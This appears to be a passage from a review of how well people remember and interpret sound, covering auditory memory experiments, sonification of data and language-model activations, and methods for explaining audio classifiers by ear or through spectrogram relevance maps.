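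Listeners heard three excerpts of sound textures, each lasting between 40 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds, and judged whether the first or the last was the odd one out. In one task, two excerpts came from the same texture and the third came from a different one. The 12 people whose results the researchers analyzed did better as the excerpts got longer. In the other task, all three excerpts came from the same texture, and two were identical. Listeners did well with very short excerpts and worse with longer ones, even though longer excerpts contain more differences.

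We would expect this if listeners keep only the averages. Two very short excerpts of rain have different averages because they contain different drops. Over two and a half seconds, the differences even out and the excerpts sound alike. Longer excerpts also put more time between the details being compared, so McDermott and colleagues checked whether this delay could explain the decline. When they put almost three seconds of silence between short excerpts, listeners did about as well as without it.

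When one person spoke German, which the participants did not understand, longer excerpts were easier to tell apart. With 7, 29 or 115 people speaking at once, longer excerpts were harder to tell apart, and performance declined more for bigger crowds. McDermott and colleagues suggest that memory can hold a limited number of acoustic events, and that once it is full, later events overwrite earlier ones. Participants did no better when they tried to remember only the beginning of an excerpt, even when a short silence separated it from the rest.

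When a feature is active in noisy recordings, a longer clip makes it easier to recognize the sound as rain or a crowd, but harder to hear the particular event that activated the feature. An event that doesn't belong, such as a bird call over a stream, still stands out even in a long clip. People can also learn the details of a stretch of noise if they hear it many times, so looping a short excerpt may help.

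### Memory after seconds, days and a week

Bigelow and Poremba's two tones came from an experiment with 54 students on how quickly people forget sounds. In each trial, a student heard a tone, waited between 1 and 32 seconds, heard a second tone and said whether it was the same. The students also did this task with two shades of red and with two vibrations felt through a metal bar. The researchers chose each pair so that people would be right about 90% of the time after a one-second wait.

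In a second experiment with everyday items, three groups of 24 students heard 60 five-second recordings, watched 60 silent videos and handled 60 objects they could not see. They later had to distinguish half of these from new items. A separate group had correctly identified every item, so all the sounds were easy to recognize. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both experiments.

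| Items and delay | Hearing | Sight | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stimuli, 1 second | 90.3 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| Simple stimuli, 32 seconds | 61.8 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Everyday items, same day | 88.6 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Everyday items, next day | 82.9 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Everyday items, next week | 76.3 | 79.9 | 82.8 |

With the simple stimuli, memory did not differ significantly among the three senses at delays of up to 4 seconds, but it was worse for hearing from 8 seconds on. With everyday items, memory was worse for hearing on the same day and the next day. After a week, the difference between hearing and sight was no longer significant.

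The result at 32 seconds may exaggerate how quickly people forget sounds. Each task used only two stimuli, so anyone who could label them only had to remember a word. The vibrations were at 60 and 205 Hz, a more than threefold difference, so a person could label them "slow" and "fast". The tones were 1.8% apart, and the identification experiments show that tones this close are very hard to label in isolation. The pairs were matched for how easily people could tell them apart, but this didn't ensure that they were equally easy to label.

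Visscher, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Auditory Short-Term Memory Behaves Like Visual Short-Term Memory*, tested memory for sounds and images that are hard to name. The sounds were "ripples", broadband noises whose frequency content rises and falls in a regular wave. The images were patches of blurred stripes, some still and some drifting. They adjusted the differences between stimuli to each person's ability to tell them apart. Participants heard or saw one to four items in turn, then a test item, and said whether the test item had been in the list.

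As the list grew longer, accuracy fell similarly for sounds and images. In both cases people recognized the last item best, and a delay of up to 9.7 seconds lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Participants did better with the sounds overall, at 72% correct compared with 61% for moving stripes and 59% for still ones. Visscher and colleagues attribute this to the sounds being easier to tell apart, so the sounds and images were not perfectly matched.

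The two studies are compatible, because Visscher and colleagues tested only up to about 10 seconds and Bigelow and Poremba found no difference until 8. The type of sound may also matter. *Seeing is Believing, but Hearing Could Be Misleading*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2008 experiment in which people remembered complex sounds better than simple ones. If so, pure tones are a poor guide to how long people will remember a complex sound such as a scrape.

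In *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2024) asked people to detect changes in speech sounds and tones and to rate their confidence. As in vision, people sometimes knew exactly what had changed and sometimes only sensed that something had. A listener who only senses that one clip is different could sort clips correctly without being able to describe the feature.

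### Larger sets, labels and practice

In most tests with large numbers of items, people remember what they hear less well than what they see. In *Recognition memory for common sounds*, Miller and Tanis gave separate groups 350 printed words, spoken words or common sounds, then showed or played them 100 pairs of items and asked them to pick the one in each pair that they had already seen or heard. They were right 84%, 75% and 69% of the time, respectively (guessing would give 50%). In *Auditory recognition memory is inferior to visual recognition memory*, Cohen, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tested music, isolated sounds such as a dog barking, and whole scenes such as talk in a pool hall. People remembered sounds less well than pictures in every condition, even when they received extra information to help them. Bigelow and Poremba note that a follow-up study found the same weakness in professional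 musicians.

The gap between people's memory for sounds and for images depends on which images are used. *A Functional MRI Paradigm for Efficient Mapping of Memory Encoding* (2021) measured how well 60 participants told old items from new ones, using d′, on which guessing scores 0. Participants scored 0.99 for sounds and 1.48 for images, but their image scores were 1.87 for scenes and only 1.21 for faces. Faces resemble one another more than scenes do, and so do the sounds that activate a single feature. Comparing those sounds with varied photographs could therefore make memory for sounds look worse than it is.

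Memory for a sound also depends on what the listener takes it to be. Bower and Holyoak (1973), in *Encoding and Recognition Memory for Naturalistic Sounds*, played ambiguous sounds, such as one that could be either crickets or sonar. Some participants labeled the sounds themselves and others received labels. Participants recognized a sound much more often if it had the same label in the test as when they first heard it. Familiar sources also help. When musicians hear three tones and then judge whether a fourth has the same timbre as one of them, they do better with recorded instruments than with altered tones that don't suggest any instrument.

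This makes it harder to tell a failure of perception from a lack of vocabulary. A listener without a name for a scrape will find it harder to describe and may also remember it less well. Teaching people names for the sounds could therefore reduce mistakes that look like forgetting, even with the same recordings and delays.

Memory for sounds depends only partly on labels and attention. In *Detailed long-term memory for unattended, irrelevant, and incidentally encoded auditory information*, Hutmacher and Kuhbandner asked 51 people to watch a rapid stream of words and ignore the everyday sounds playing at the same time. In a surprise test that paired each sound with a similar one, participants showed detailed memory for the sounds they had been told to ignore. People evidently remember more about sounds than their difficulty in describing them suggests.

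Practice improves memory for sounds only slowly. In experiments from 2016, people studied pictures and sounds, took a memory test, trained on each sound and took a second test. In the first two experiments, they still remembered the pictures better after training. Training improved memory for sounds only in the third, in which people practiced the specific sounds for three days and their memory of the pictures had three days to fade. In a fourth experiment, visual memory seemed to hold more, whereas auditory memory lasted longer. This is consistent with Bigelow and Poremba's finding that the gap between visual and auditory memory shrank from 8 points on the same day to under 4 after a week, although they could not rule out that it shrank by chance.

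A researcher who spends months listening to one model's features may therefore improve, but no one has tested this. Practicing with particular recordings for three days is also very different from learning to interpret new ones.

### Nine clips in turn, nine images together

No one in these experiments was asked to find what nine recordings have in common, so applying the results to that task is an inference. But if nine clips play in order, the time between the end of one clip and the start of another can be calculated from the lengths of the clips and pauses.

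| Clip | Pause | Longest delay | Pairs at least 8 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 36 |
| 2 seconds | 1 second | 22 seconds | 15 of 36 |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 43 seconds | 21 of 36 |

When nine images are on a screen, a viewer can look from any one to any other in a fraction of a second. If memory for sounds becomes worse than memory for images at a delay of roughly 8 seconds, delay alone should put listeners at little disadvantage with half-second clips and a considerable one with five-second clips. The disadvantage may be larger at every length, because Bigelow and Poremba's listeners waited in silence, whereas here other clips fill the delay. Visscher and colleagues tested only up to four items, and found that each additional item lowered accuracy for both images and sounds.

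The difficulty should also depend on the feature. If all nine clips contain a barking dog, the listener can remember the word "dog" and check each clip against it, so hearing them one after another should add little difficulty. If the clips share a particular pitch, pulse rate or brief event within a noise, the listener has no such word to rely on and must remember the sound itself. The most likely mistake is too broad a description, such as "dog" for a feature that responds only to small dogs, or "rain" for one that responds to a particular pattern of drops.

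Listeners may do better at choosing between two new clips than at describing the feature. Visscher and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they had heard a sound before if it resembled several sounds in the list, not just one. A new clip that resembles most of the nine should therefore feel familiar, so the listener could pick it without knowing what they share. Listeners may also answer "no" more often if the nine clips are very alike. Gillespie and Cox (2023) found that when the sounds people studied were more alike, they were less likely to call any test sound old, whether or not they had heard it. Asking listeners to choose between two clips, instead of judging one at a time, would avoid most of this shift toward "no".

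However, repeated exposure can help people learn details they would otherwise lose, and a common element occurs in all nine clips. The experiments that showed this benefit repeated exactly the same noise, while a feature's examples usually vary.

Letting listeners replay any two clips back to back would cut the delay between them to about a second, and at that delay people did as well with sounds as with images. If listeners still did much worse than people looking at images, forgetting during the delay could not be the main reason.

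## How well can people read data that has been turned into sound?

A researcher can play the recordings that activate an audio feature, but the activations of a text or sensor feature must be converted into sound before anyone can hear them. *Sonification* uses non-speech sound to convey data. Walker and Nees (2011), in *Theory of Sonification*, quote a standard definition of it as the transformation of "data relations into perceived relations in an acoustic signal". Because the designer chooses the sounds, a good design can avoid some of the limits of hearing. Listeners follow the overall shape of a simple series fairly well, but are poor at reading exact values and at following several series at once.

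### Three kinds of sonification

*Audification* plays the data directly as a waveform. Each number sets the position of the loudspeaker at one instant, and the playback speed brings the result into the range people can hear. Ground vibrations, for example, become audible when sped up. *Dialog*, a master's thesis in sound design (Füllemann, 2025), cites work in which people classified seismic events by ear with more than 90% accuracy. In another case, the researcher Robert Alexander heard the Sun's rotation as a swelling hum in solar wind data, though it was not evident from looking at the raw data.

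Audification needs a long series in a meaningful order, and neural networks seldom provide one. Standard digital audio uses 44,100 numbers per second, so one feature's activations on a 1,000-word passage would last about 23 milliseconds. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so if a designer instead played all their activations one after another, shuffling the neurons would change the sound without changing what the model computes.

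*Parameter mapping*, the most common way to turn data into sound, uses data values to control properties of a sound such as pitch, loudness or timbre. One value can control several properties, and several values can jointly control a single property.

*Model-based sonification* turns the data into a virtual object that stays silent until the user interacts with it. In one design, the data points are masses attached to springs. The user sends a shock wave through them from a chosen spot, and their movements produce the sound. Someone could use this to hear whether two clusters of activations sound alike. Most experiments with listeners have used parameter mapping, usually of data values to pitch.

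### From activations to notes

Equal ratios of frequency sound like roughly equal steps in pitch, so designers commonly use

f(v) = f_low × (f_high / f_low)^((v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min))

Here v is the data value, v_min and v_max are the ends of its range, and f_low and f_high are the lowest and highest frequencies.

Suppose a feature's activations on five successive words are 0, 1, 4, 8 and 2, and the notes run from 200 to 3200 Hz, or four octaves. If v_max is 8, an activation of 4 is halfway up the range and produces 200 × 16^0.5 = 800 Hz. The table shows this mapping and three alternatives, all in hertz.

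| Activation | Equal ratios | Equal steps in hertz | Equal ratios, reversed | Equal ratios, v_max = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 3200 | 200 |
| 1 | 283 | 575 | 2263 | 207 |
| 4 | 800 | 1700 | 800 | 230 |
| 8 | 3200 | 3200 | 200 | 264 |
| 2 | 400 | 950 | 1600 | 214 |

With equal frequency ratios, each unit of activation raises the note by half an octave. The rise from 4 to 8 covers two octaves, four times as much as the rise from 0 to 1. With equal steps in hertz, the rise from 0 to 1 covers 1.5 octaves and the rise from 4 to 8 covers only 0.9, so a rise of one unit sounds larger than a rise of four. If higher activations are mapped to lower notes instead, the peak becomes the lowest note.

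The last column shows the notes if the feature reaches 80 elsewhere in the dataset and the designer scales to that maximum. All five notes fall within half an octave. The notes for 1 and 2 differ by about 3.5%, which people can hear when the notes are played back to back, but they could not name either note heard alone. Scaling each passage to its own maximum avoids this, but then a passage that barely activates the feature sounds as dramatic as one that activates it strongly.

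Neuhoff (2019) notes in *Is Sonification Doomed to Fail?* that people hear an increase in pitch, loudness or tempo as larger than an equal decrease. Even with a consistent scale, a feature that rose and then fell by the same amount could therefore seem to end up stronger than it began.

### Does a higher note mean more?

The psychologist Bruce Walker has studied which direction and scale listeners expect. He uses *magnitude estimation*, in which people put a number on what they perceive. In *Consistency of magnitude estimations with conceptual data dimensions used for sonification* (Walker, 2007), 209 undergraduates took part in the first of two experiments. In *Universal Design of Auditory Graphs*, Walker and Mauney (2010) repeated the procedure with 45 blind and visually impaired people and compared the results.

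Participants heard ten tones between 90 and 3200 Hz, one at a time and twice each, in random order. They gave each tone a number for the temperature, size or amount of money, for example, that it seemed to represent. They chose the first number freely and judged the other tones relative to it. The researchers then fitted the curve

y = b xᵐ

where y is the average estimate and x is the frequency. The sign of m gives the expected direction, and its size gives the scale.

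Among sighted listeners who expected higher tones to mean more, m was 0.65 for temperature and 1.36 for money. Doubling the frequency therefore multiplied the apparent temperature by about 1.6 and the apparent amount of money by about 2.6, even though the tones were the same. To make a value seem twice as large, a designer would have to almost triple the frequency for temperature but multiply it by only about 1.7 for money.

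Listeners also disagreed about whether a higher tone meant more or less of something. The table shows how many consistently chose each direction and leaves out the few who showed no consistent direction.

| What the tone represented | Sighted: more / less | Blind: more / less |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 18 / 0 | 7 / 2 |
| Pressure | 13 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| Temperature | 11 / 6 | 10 / 0 |
| Dollars | 9 / 8 | 3 / 4 |
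| Size | 9 / 10 | 4 / 4 |

In both groups, listeners agreed about velocity but split over size. The groups differed most clearly over temperature. All the blind listeners who responded in a consistent direction took higher pitch to mean hotter, but a third of the sighted ones took it to mean colder. When the researchers varied tempo instead of pitch, sighted listeners split 9 to 9 on whether faster meant larger, while blind listeners favored larger by 6 to 1.

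One blind participant associated lower pitch with more money, explaining that a dropped coin makes a high clink and a bag of coins a low thud. Four of the five people who had become blind before age 18 made this association, while both of those who lost their sight later associated higher pitch with more money. People who grew up with visual graphs may have learned that up means more, but seven people are too few to show this.

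The two groups agreed more on scale. Their values of m correlated at 0.96 across the mappings, partly because some values were positive and others negative. The 15 positive pairs alone correlated at about 0.85.

Activations are less familiar to listeners than quantities like temperature. Listeners may split evenly on whether a high note means a larger or smaller activation if they think of it as the size of a response, but they will probably agree if they think of it as speed. A researcher can tell them beforehand which it means, but these experiments did not test how well such instructions work.

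### Auditory graphs compared with visual ones

In 1997, John Flowers and colleagues found that people judged correlations about as well from scatterplots they heard as from scatterplots they saw. *Flowers Revisited* (2024) repeats part of that experiment with 21 people and 24 datasets of 50 points each. The auditory version played the points twice from left to right, taking three seconds each time, with higher points as higher notes. Participants rated each correlation on a slider from perfectly negative to perfectly positive.

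When participants judged scatterplots, each person's estimates correlated with the true values at an average of 0.95 by eye and 0.85 by ear. The least accurate viewer scored 0.84, about as well as the average listener, while the least accurate listener scored 0.42. When the researchers averaged the estimates over all participants, the difference between seeing and hearing almost disappeared, because individual errors canceled out. Interpretability researchers usually study a feature alone or with a few colleagues, so they would benefit little from such averaging. Participants who saw and heard the scatterplot together also scored 0.95, so adding sound did not improve accuracy over sight alone.

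Nees and Walker (2008), in *Data Density and Trend Reversals in Auditory Graphs*, tested how well students could judge trends and exact values by ear. They played ten-second graphs of an invented stock price as piano notes. The price ranged from $6 to $106, and the notes ranged from 98 Hz to just under 2000 Hz. Each second represented one hour of trading. One group of 32 students said whether the price rose, fell or stayed the same during a particular hour, and another group of 32 estimated the price at a particular time. Both groups could replay the graphs as often as they liked.

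When the price moved in one direction throughout, the students who judged trends were almost always right. Both groups did worse when the price changed direction, which it did up to three times. After setting aside the other factors, reversals accounted for 57% of the variation in the price errors, and the number of notes per second accounted for 9%. However, every graph covered the whole price range, so graphs with more reversals also had larger jumps between notes, and either could have caused the difficulty. A feature that switches on and off abruptly would have both reversals and large jumps.

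To estimate a price, the listener has to find the right second, judge the pitch there, compare it with the note for the opening price, which the researchers disclosed, and convert the difference into dollars. Judging the pitch is close to identifying a tone heard alone, and people can identify about six different tones that way. Dividing a $100 range into six bands would make each about $17 wide, although knowing the opening price probably helped the students do better than that. More reference tones may help, much as gridlines do on a chart. *Representation of negative numbers* describes a 2016 study by Metatla and colleagues in which several reference tones made people's estimates more accurate.

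Other results that Nees and Walker review are mixed. In one study, people drew graphs with over 80% accuracy after hearing them, and in another they distinguished straight lines from exponential curves 84% of the time. A 1993 study found that sound conveyed the center and range of a dataset better than a picture did. But in a 2002 study, only 25% of people recognized a steadily rising line, and most took it for a parabola. The designers had also made the sound seem to move up and down in the headphones as the values changed. People judge the height of a sound source poorly, so this cue probably confused them.

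### Following several series at once

Comparing several data series at once is harder by ear than on a visual graph, where a viewer can see the lines cross or separate. *Thirteen Years of Reflection on Auditory Graphing* (Flowers, 2005) reports that listeners find it extremely difficult to follow three or more continuous streams, even when each has a distinct timbre. Flowers recommends instead playing segments one after another, each short enough to remember.

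Assigning a different property of one sound to each variable also has limits. Flowers advises against using loudness for exact quantities, because loudness depends on the surrounding sounds and the listener's equipment. Neuhoff adds that a change in loudness can alter the pitch or timbre people hear, so a change in one variable can sound like a change in another. Some combinations still work. A hospital pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat and lowers the pitch as the patient's blood oxygen falls, so a doctor can follow heart rate and blood oxygen from one stream of beeps.

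Practice helps people read more complex displays. In *Measuring the Effects of Display Design and Individual Differences* (Schuett, 2019), about 100 people tried to identify trends in several weather or health variables played at once. An expert designed some of the displays, and the rest assigned sounds to variables arbitrarily. At first, people did better with the expert's weather display than with the arbitrary health display. After less than an hour of practice, average accuracy rose to a similar level for all the displays. A design that matches first expectations may therefore matter little to a researcher who uses the same tool every day.

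Even with practice, nobody could be expected to follow all the features an SAE has active at once, since there can be 80 or more. The listener would have to choose one or two beforehand and would miss anything interesting in the others.

### Timing, rhythm and busy eyes

Sound is best suited to questions about timing. Neuhoff argues that sight is usually more precise than hearing for everything except time. People can distinguish directions about 60 times more finely by eye than by ear, but their hearing is very sensitive to rhythm. Flowers reports that people listening to scatterplots can notice gaps, outliers and even differences in how the data were rounded, which viewers may miss.

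People can also listen to data while looking at something else. A researcher could watch a video of a robot and hear a click whenever a chosen feature became active. They might notice that the clicks come in pairs, or always just before the gripper closes. SAE features suit this method because they are inactive most of the time, so silence can represent zero. The clicks would give little information about the strength of each activation, which a plot would show better.

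Despite decades of work, few people use sonification for complex data. Neuhoff points out that most sonifications in everyday use are simple alerts, such as seat belt warnings. He suggests mapping data to events that people recognize, such as footsteps, instead of to pitch and loudness. This might make a display easier to follow, but if a model's text feature sounds like footsteps, listeners may start to associate it with walking.

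### Language models turned into music

Several projects have turned the hidden states of language models into sound. Hidden states are the lists of activations a model computes for each word or part of a word. For *LLM Sonification*, the programmer tedkyi ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 1,000 sentences to find the 16 directions along which each layer's activity varies most. When a user enters a new sentence, a flute, a clarinet and strings play one note per word, based on the first, middle and last sets of activations respectively. The web page highlights each word as its notes play.

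The highlighting is useful because the notes alone cannot show what the model is responding to. But listeners have to follow three streams over a bass drone, which is at the limit Flowers describes. The directions of greatest variation are also not necessarily features. One direction could mix several features, and a rarely active feature might have little effect on any of the 16 directions.

Füllemann first sonified BERT, a model that represents text, and then built a virtual reality experience around Qwen, which generates text. In the first version, Füllemann took the 20 largest numbers in a word's hidden state and turned their positions in the list into the frequencies of a bell. Those positions are arbitrary, so a high note means nothing by itself, but similar hidden states still produce similar bell sounds. In a later version, Füllemann noticed that punctuation marks sounded alike in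 some layers.

Thirteen people tried a prototype of the virtual reality version. Eleven of them filled in a form on how pleasant, exciting and controllable it felt, and most found it pleasant. Nine did not realize that their own movements were changing the sound. Füllemann tested the experience, not whether people learned anything about the model. Füllemann also doubts that the earlier BERT version offers valuable new insight into how a model works, partly because listeners have trouble remembering different chords and timbres.

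In the student project *Listening to Black Boxes*, Yu (2026) plans to map the internal values of language models to pitch, loudness and timbre, and asks whether a model that works well might also sound beautiful. *LLM Forest Orchestra* turns hidden states and attention patterns (which show how much each word draws on the others) into layered music, with a choice of scales. However, beautiful sound would be weak evidence of anything in the model, because rounding notes to a pentatonic scale (five notes per octave) makes almost any series of numbers sound pleasant.

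None of these projects reports a test of whether listeners learn something true about the model, and there seems to be no such test elsewhere. A simple one would not be hard to run, because *LLM Forest Orchestra* can already make music from mock hidden states instead of a real model's. Researchers could play people both kinds and ask a question with a checkable answer, such as which of two sentences repeats a phrase. If people did no better with the real hidden states, they would have learned nothing about the model from the music. Even if they did better, researchers would still have to compare the sound with a plot of the same numbers, and with the sentences alone.

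Even a successful sonification of this kind would show when a feature is active, but not what it represents. A listener might learn that feature 17,204 was active on the third and ninth words of a sentence, but they would still have to read the words to find out why.

### When a heat map is no use

A blind person may be able to perceive an explanation only through sound or touch. Relevance maps usually appear as colored heat maps over the image. Choudhury (2026) points out in *The Perceptual Gap* that these maps are useless to blind people and to many with low vision, who may be unable to see the colors or the image underneath. Yet many of them rely on image models. Lookout and TapTapSee, two apps that describe what a phone's camera captures, each have more than 500,000 downloads on Android.

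Researchers have paid little attention to how well people can read data that has been turned into sound. Choudhury searched four leading venues for research on accessibility and human-computer interaction and found 147 papers that mentioned accessibility, AI and explanation. Only five were relevant, and another five came from elsewhere.

Turning the heat map into sound would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a blind person moves a finger across a touchscreen and hears a higher note wherever the image mattered more to the model. They would learn that the model relied on a region at the lower left, but not what the image showed there. A sighted person gets both from the same picture.

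A person or another model therefore has to name the parts of the image. Choudhury describes ImageExplorer, which divides an image into components that the user can explore, and suggests combining such tools with heat maps. The user could then hear, for example, that the model had relied mostly on the dog's collar. This is more useful than the confidence percentage that existing apps tend to give, but it adds a source of error. If the program that labels the parts mistakes a scarf for a collar, the explanation will be wrong even if the relevance scores are faithful.

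Blind users often cannot check such an explanation themselves. Choudhury notes that they can confirm some details by touch, hearing or smell, but may have no way to check colors or a distant background. Deaf people face a smaller gap with audio models because they can read captions and text explanations. They can also see spectrograms, but these are hard to interpret without training.

Spoken explanations are slower to take in than a picture, and braille displays are not available everywhere. Experience can speed up listening, since many blind people listen to their computers at speeds that Flowers says sighted people cannot understand. Practiced listeners might also do better with auditory graphs than most studies suggest. Flowers and colleagues originally wanted to help blind users but could not recruit enough of them. Much of the evidence on auditory graphs therefore comes from sighted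 students with little practice, who are probably a poor guide to how well an experienced blind listener could use a relevance map in sound.

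## Do people understand an audio model better by listening or by looking?

A researcher can play the parts of a recording that influenced an audio model's output, without having to invent a mapping from activations to notes. Researchers often show a picture instead. Many audio models take a spectrogram as input, so methods designed for photographs, such as relevance maps, also work on them. In one comparison of the two formats, people learned more about a model's mistakes by listening than by looking, but they learned very little either way.

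### Why a spectrogram is not an ordinary picture

A program makes a spectrogram by cutting a recording into short, overlapping windows and measuring the energy in each window at each frequency. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) studied networks that recognize spoken digits. They used 57-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 4.4 milliseconds. These give one measurement about every 18 Hz but blur events shorter than the window. Longer windows would show pitch in finer detail but timing in less.

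Both axes of a photograph measure distance, and a dog remains a dog wherever it is in the frame. The axes of a spectrogram measure time and frequency, so moving a sound sideways changes only when it happens, but moving it up changes its pitch. A stretched photograph of a dog still shows a dog, though an oddly shaped one, whereas stretching a spectrogram's frequency axis by half can make a man's voice resemble a woman's.

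Objects in a photograph hide what is behind them, so each point usually belongs to one object, but sounds add together. If a voice and an engine both have energy at 300 Hz at the same moment, the same spot in the spectrogram contains both, and a relevance map that highlights the spot can't show which one the model used.

A single sound can also appear in many separate places on a spectrogram. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has energy at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, and these *harmonics* appear as horizontal stripes. A second voice at 250 Hz adds its own stripes among them, and the two sets overlap at 1000 Hz. A viewer has to work out which stripes belong together, while a listener usually groups the harmonics without effort.

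People can learn to read spectrograms to some extent. Phoneticians recognize an "s" as a cloud of energy at high frequencies, a vowel as a few thick bands, and a "p" as a gap followed by a thin vertical line. With long practice, a few experts have learned to work out much of an unfamiliar sentence without hearing it. The skill depends on knowing which sounds a mouth can make and which sequences a language allows, so it would be of little use for recognizing a scrape or a faulty pump.

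### Synthesizing a sound that excites a unit

Feature visualization has a counterpart in sound. *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), a blog post, applies it to wav2vec2, a Facebook model trained on 53,000 hours of unlabeled speech. For every 20 milliseconds of sound, the model produces a list of 768 numbers. The aim, in rough symbols, is to find the sound x that maximizes

a(x, t) − N(x, t) − S(x)

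where a(x, t) is the unit's activation at a chosen moment t, N(x, t) is the activation of neighboring units at that moment, and S(x) is the amount of sound at all other times.

The program first gives every frequency a random strength and divides it by the frequency, which keeps high frequencies from dominating. It converts the result into a waveform, shifts it slightly in time and adds a little noise, for the same reason that jittering helps with images. Then it adjusts the strengths to raise the quantity above, and repeats.

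The post describes the sounds for units in the earlier transformer layers as faintly speech-like and suggests that they might be phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) or parts of phonemes. Maximizing a unit's activation over the whole recording instead of at one moment gave chaotic sounds with some repetition. The post reports no test with other listeners, and its author knew that the model had learned from speech, which makes it easier to hear speech in an ambiguous noise. In a fair test, people who didn't know this would match each synthetic sound to real recordings that activate the same unit.

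### Projecting activity back onto a recording

Another method starts from a real recording and asks which parts of it activated a particular filter. Yadav (2022), in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*, applied it to networks that recognize everyday sounds. A convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, W. *Transposed convolution* goes in the other direction:

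x̂ = Wᵀa

Here a is the filter's activation at each moment, and x̂ is a signal as long as the layer's input. Suppose a filter has weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts each sample from the one before it. If its activation is 3 at one moment and 0 at all others, the projection puts 3 and −3 at the two samples responsible and sets the rest to zero. Repeating this back through the layers produces a waveform that people can play. Some layers keep only the largest of several neighboring values, and the program can reverse those layers only approximately.

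Yadav compared a network trained on labeled sounds with one that had learned, without labels, to match excerpts of the same recording. By Yadav's own judgment, the clearest sounds from the first network came from its middle layers, while the second produced clear sounds at every depth. Subtracting the projected sounds from the recordings drastically lowered the network's performance, which suggests that those sounds contain something the network needs.

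This evidence doesn't rule out a projection that copies the whole recording. Such a copy would sound perfectly clear, and subtracting it would leave silence, which would also ruin performance. The drop in performance is convincing only if it is larger than the drop from removing a randomly chosen, equally loud part of the recording. Yadav also measured how closely the projections resemble the original recordings, but a copy would score best on that measure too.

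### Turning a relevance map into sound

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), the method that Becker and colleagues used, computes a relevance map by working backward from the model's output. It divides the relevance of each neuron j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R(i←j) = R(j) × z(i, j) / (z(1, j) + z(2, j) + …)

where z(i, j) is what neuron i contributes to neuron j. Suppose j has a relevance of 6 and receives 2 from one neuron and 1 from another. Those neurons get 4 and 2. If the contributions were 3 and −1 instead, they would get 9 and −3, which still add up to 6. The program sums what each neuron receives and continues until it reaches the input. Negative values there mark parts of the recording that counted against the answer.

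Becker and colleagues made 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits from zero to nine in English, 50 times each. They trained one type of network on spectrograms and another on raw waveforms to identify either the digit or the speaker's gender. On both tasks, the spectrogram networks were right about 96% of the time and the waveform networks about 92%.

For gender, most of the relevance on the spectrograms was at low frequencies, which suggested that the network relied on the pitch of the voice and its first few harmonics. To test this, the researchers scaled the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by 1.5 and the women's by 0.66. Accuracy fell to 20%, so the network usually gave the opposite gender. The relevance maps were easy to interpret for gender because a viewer can read a range of frequencies off an axis. They were harder to interpret for digits, because they highlighted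 different areas for different digits but the researchers found it hard to connect those areas with particular speech sounds.

They also checked the maps of the waveform networks by setting 1% of each recording's samples to zero. Accuracy on digits fell from 92.5% to 92% when they chose the samples at random, to 85% when they chose the loudest, and to 77% when they chose those the maps marked as most relevant. The maps therefore found samples that mattered to the networks, but choosing the loudest samples caused about half as large a drop.

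In the third version of the paper, from 2023, which has the new title *AudioMNIST*, the researchers made such maps audible by multiplying the signal by its positive relevance at every point:

e = max(R, 0) × x

The parts that supported the model's answer stand out, and the parts that counted against it or made no difference fall silent.

Multiplying a waveform by its relevance can add tones that were not in the recording. If the relevance rises and falls 150 times a second, a 200 Hz tone comes out with additional tones at 50 and 350 Hz. Multiplication also loses evidence from silence. The word "six" contains a very brief silence before its final "s", and a network could use that gap to recognize the word. A heat map can mark the gap, but zero multiplied by any relevance is still zero, so a listener can't hear the gap's relevance.

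Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) used relevance maps to build filters. Their network identifies the kind of place a recording comes from, and the filters keep the frequencies that contributed to its decision. The researchers consider the filtered audio interpretable by ear.

### Splitting a recording into components

People recognize whole sounds, but a relevance map scores each point separately. In *Listen to Interpret*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) give the example of a detector that reports an alarm in a house where a dog is barking and a baby is crying. They argue that hearing the alarm by itself would tell a person much more than seeing it highlighted on a spectrogram.

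Their method begins with *non-negative matrix factorization*, which approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

Each column w of W is a pattern of frequencies, such as those in an alarm, and each row h of H gives the strength of one pattern at every moment. No entry can be negative, so patterns can add to one another but never cancel, which makes them more likely to match real parts of a sound. To hear component k alone, the program gives it a share of every cell in the spectrogram:

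X_k = X × (w_k h_k) / (WH)

with multiplication by X and division done cell by cell. If a cell has the value 10, and the alarm pattern supplies 3 of the 4 units in the approximation, the alarm gets 7.5.

A spectrogram of this kind leaves out *phase*, the position of each wave in its cycle. The program needs phase to turn the component back into sound, so it uses the phase of the original recording, which Parekh and colleagues list as a limitation.

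A second network helps identify which components matter by estimating H from the classifier's internal activity. It is trained mainly to make the components add up to the original recording and to make a weighted sum of their strengths reproduce the classifier's answer. The weights then show how much each component contributed to the answer, and the listener hears the components whose contribution is above a chosen threshold.

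Parekh and colleagues tested this on a classifier for 50 kinds of everyday sound. The second network's top answer matched the classifier's for 66% of the recordings, so about a third of the explanations came from a network that gave a different answer. At the lowest threshold, removing the selected components typically lowered the classifier's probability for its answer by about 11 percentage points, while removing the same number of random components had almost no effect. This suggests that the classifier used the selected components but often didn't depend on them heavily.

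Fifteen people then each listened to ten recordings from noise sensors in New York. For each recording, they learned the classifier's answer and heard two explanations, one from the new method and one from SLIME, an older method that keeps or removes whole segments of time or frequency. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that answer. They preferred the new method for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME for machinery impact sounds. They had no clear preference for the other sounds.

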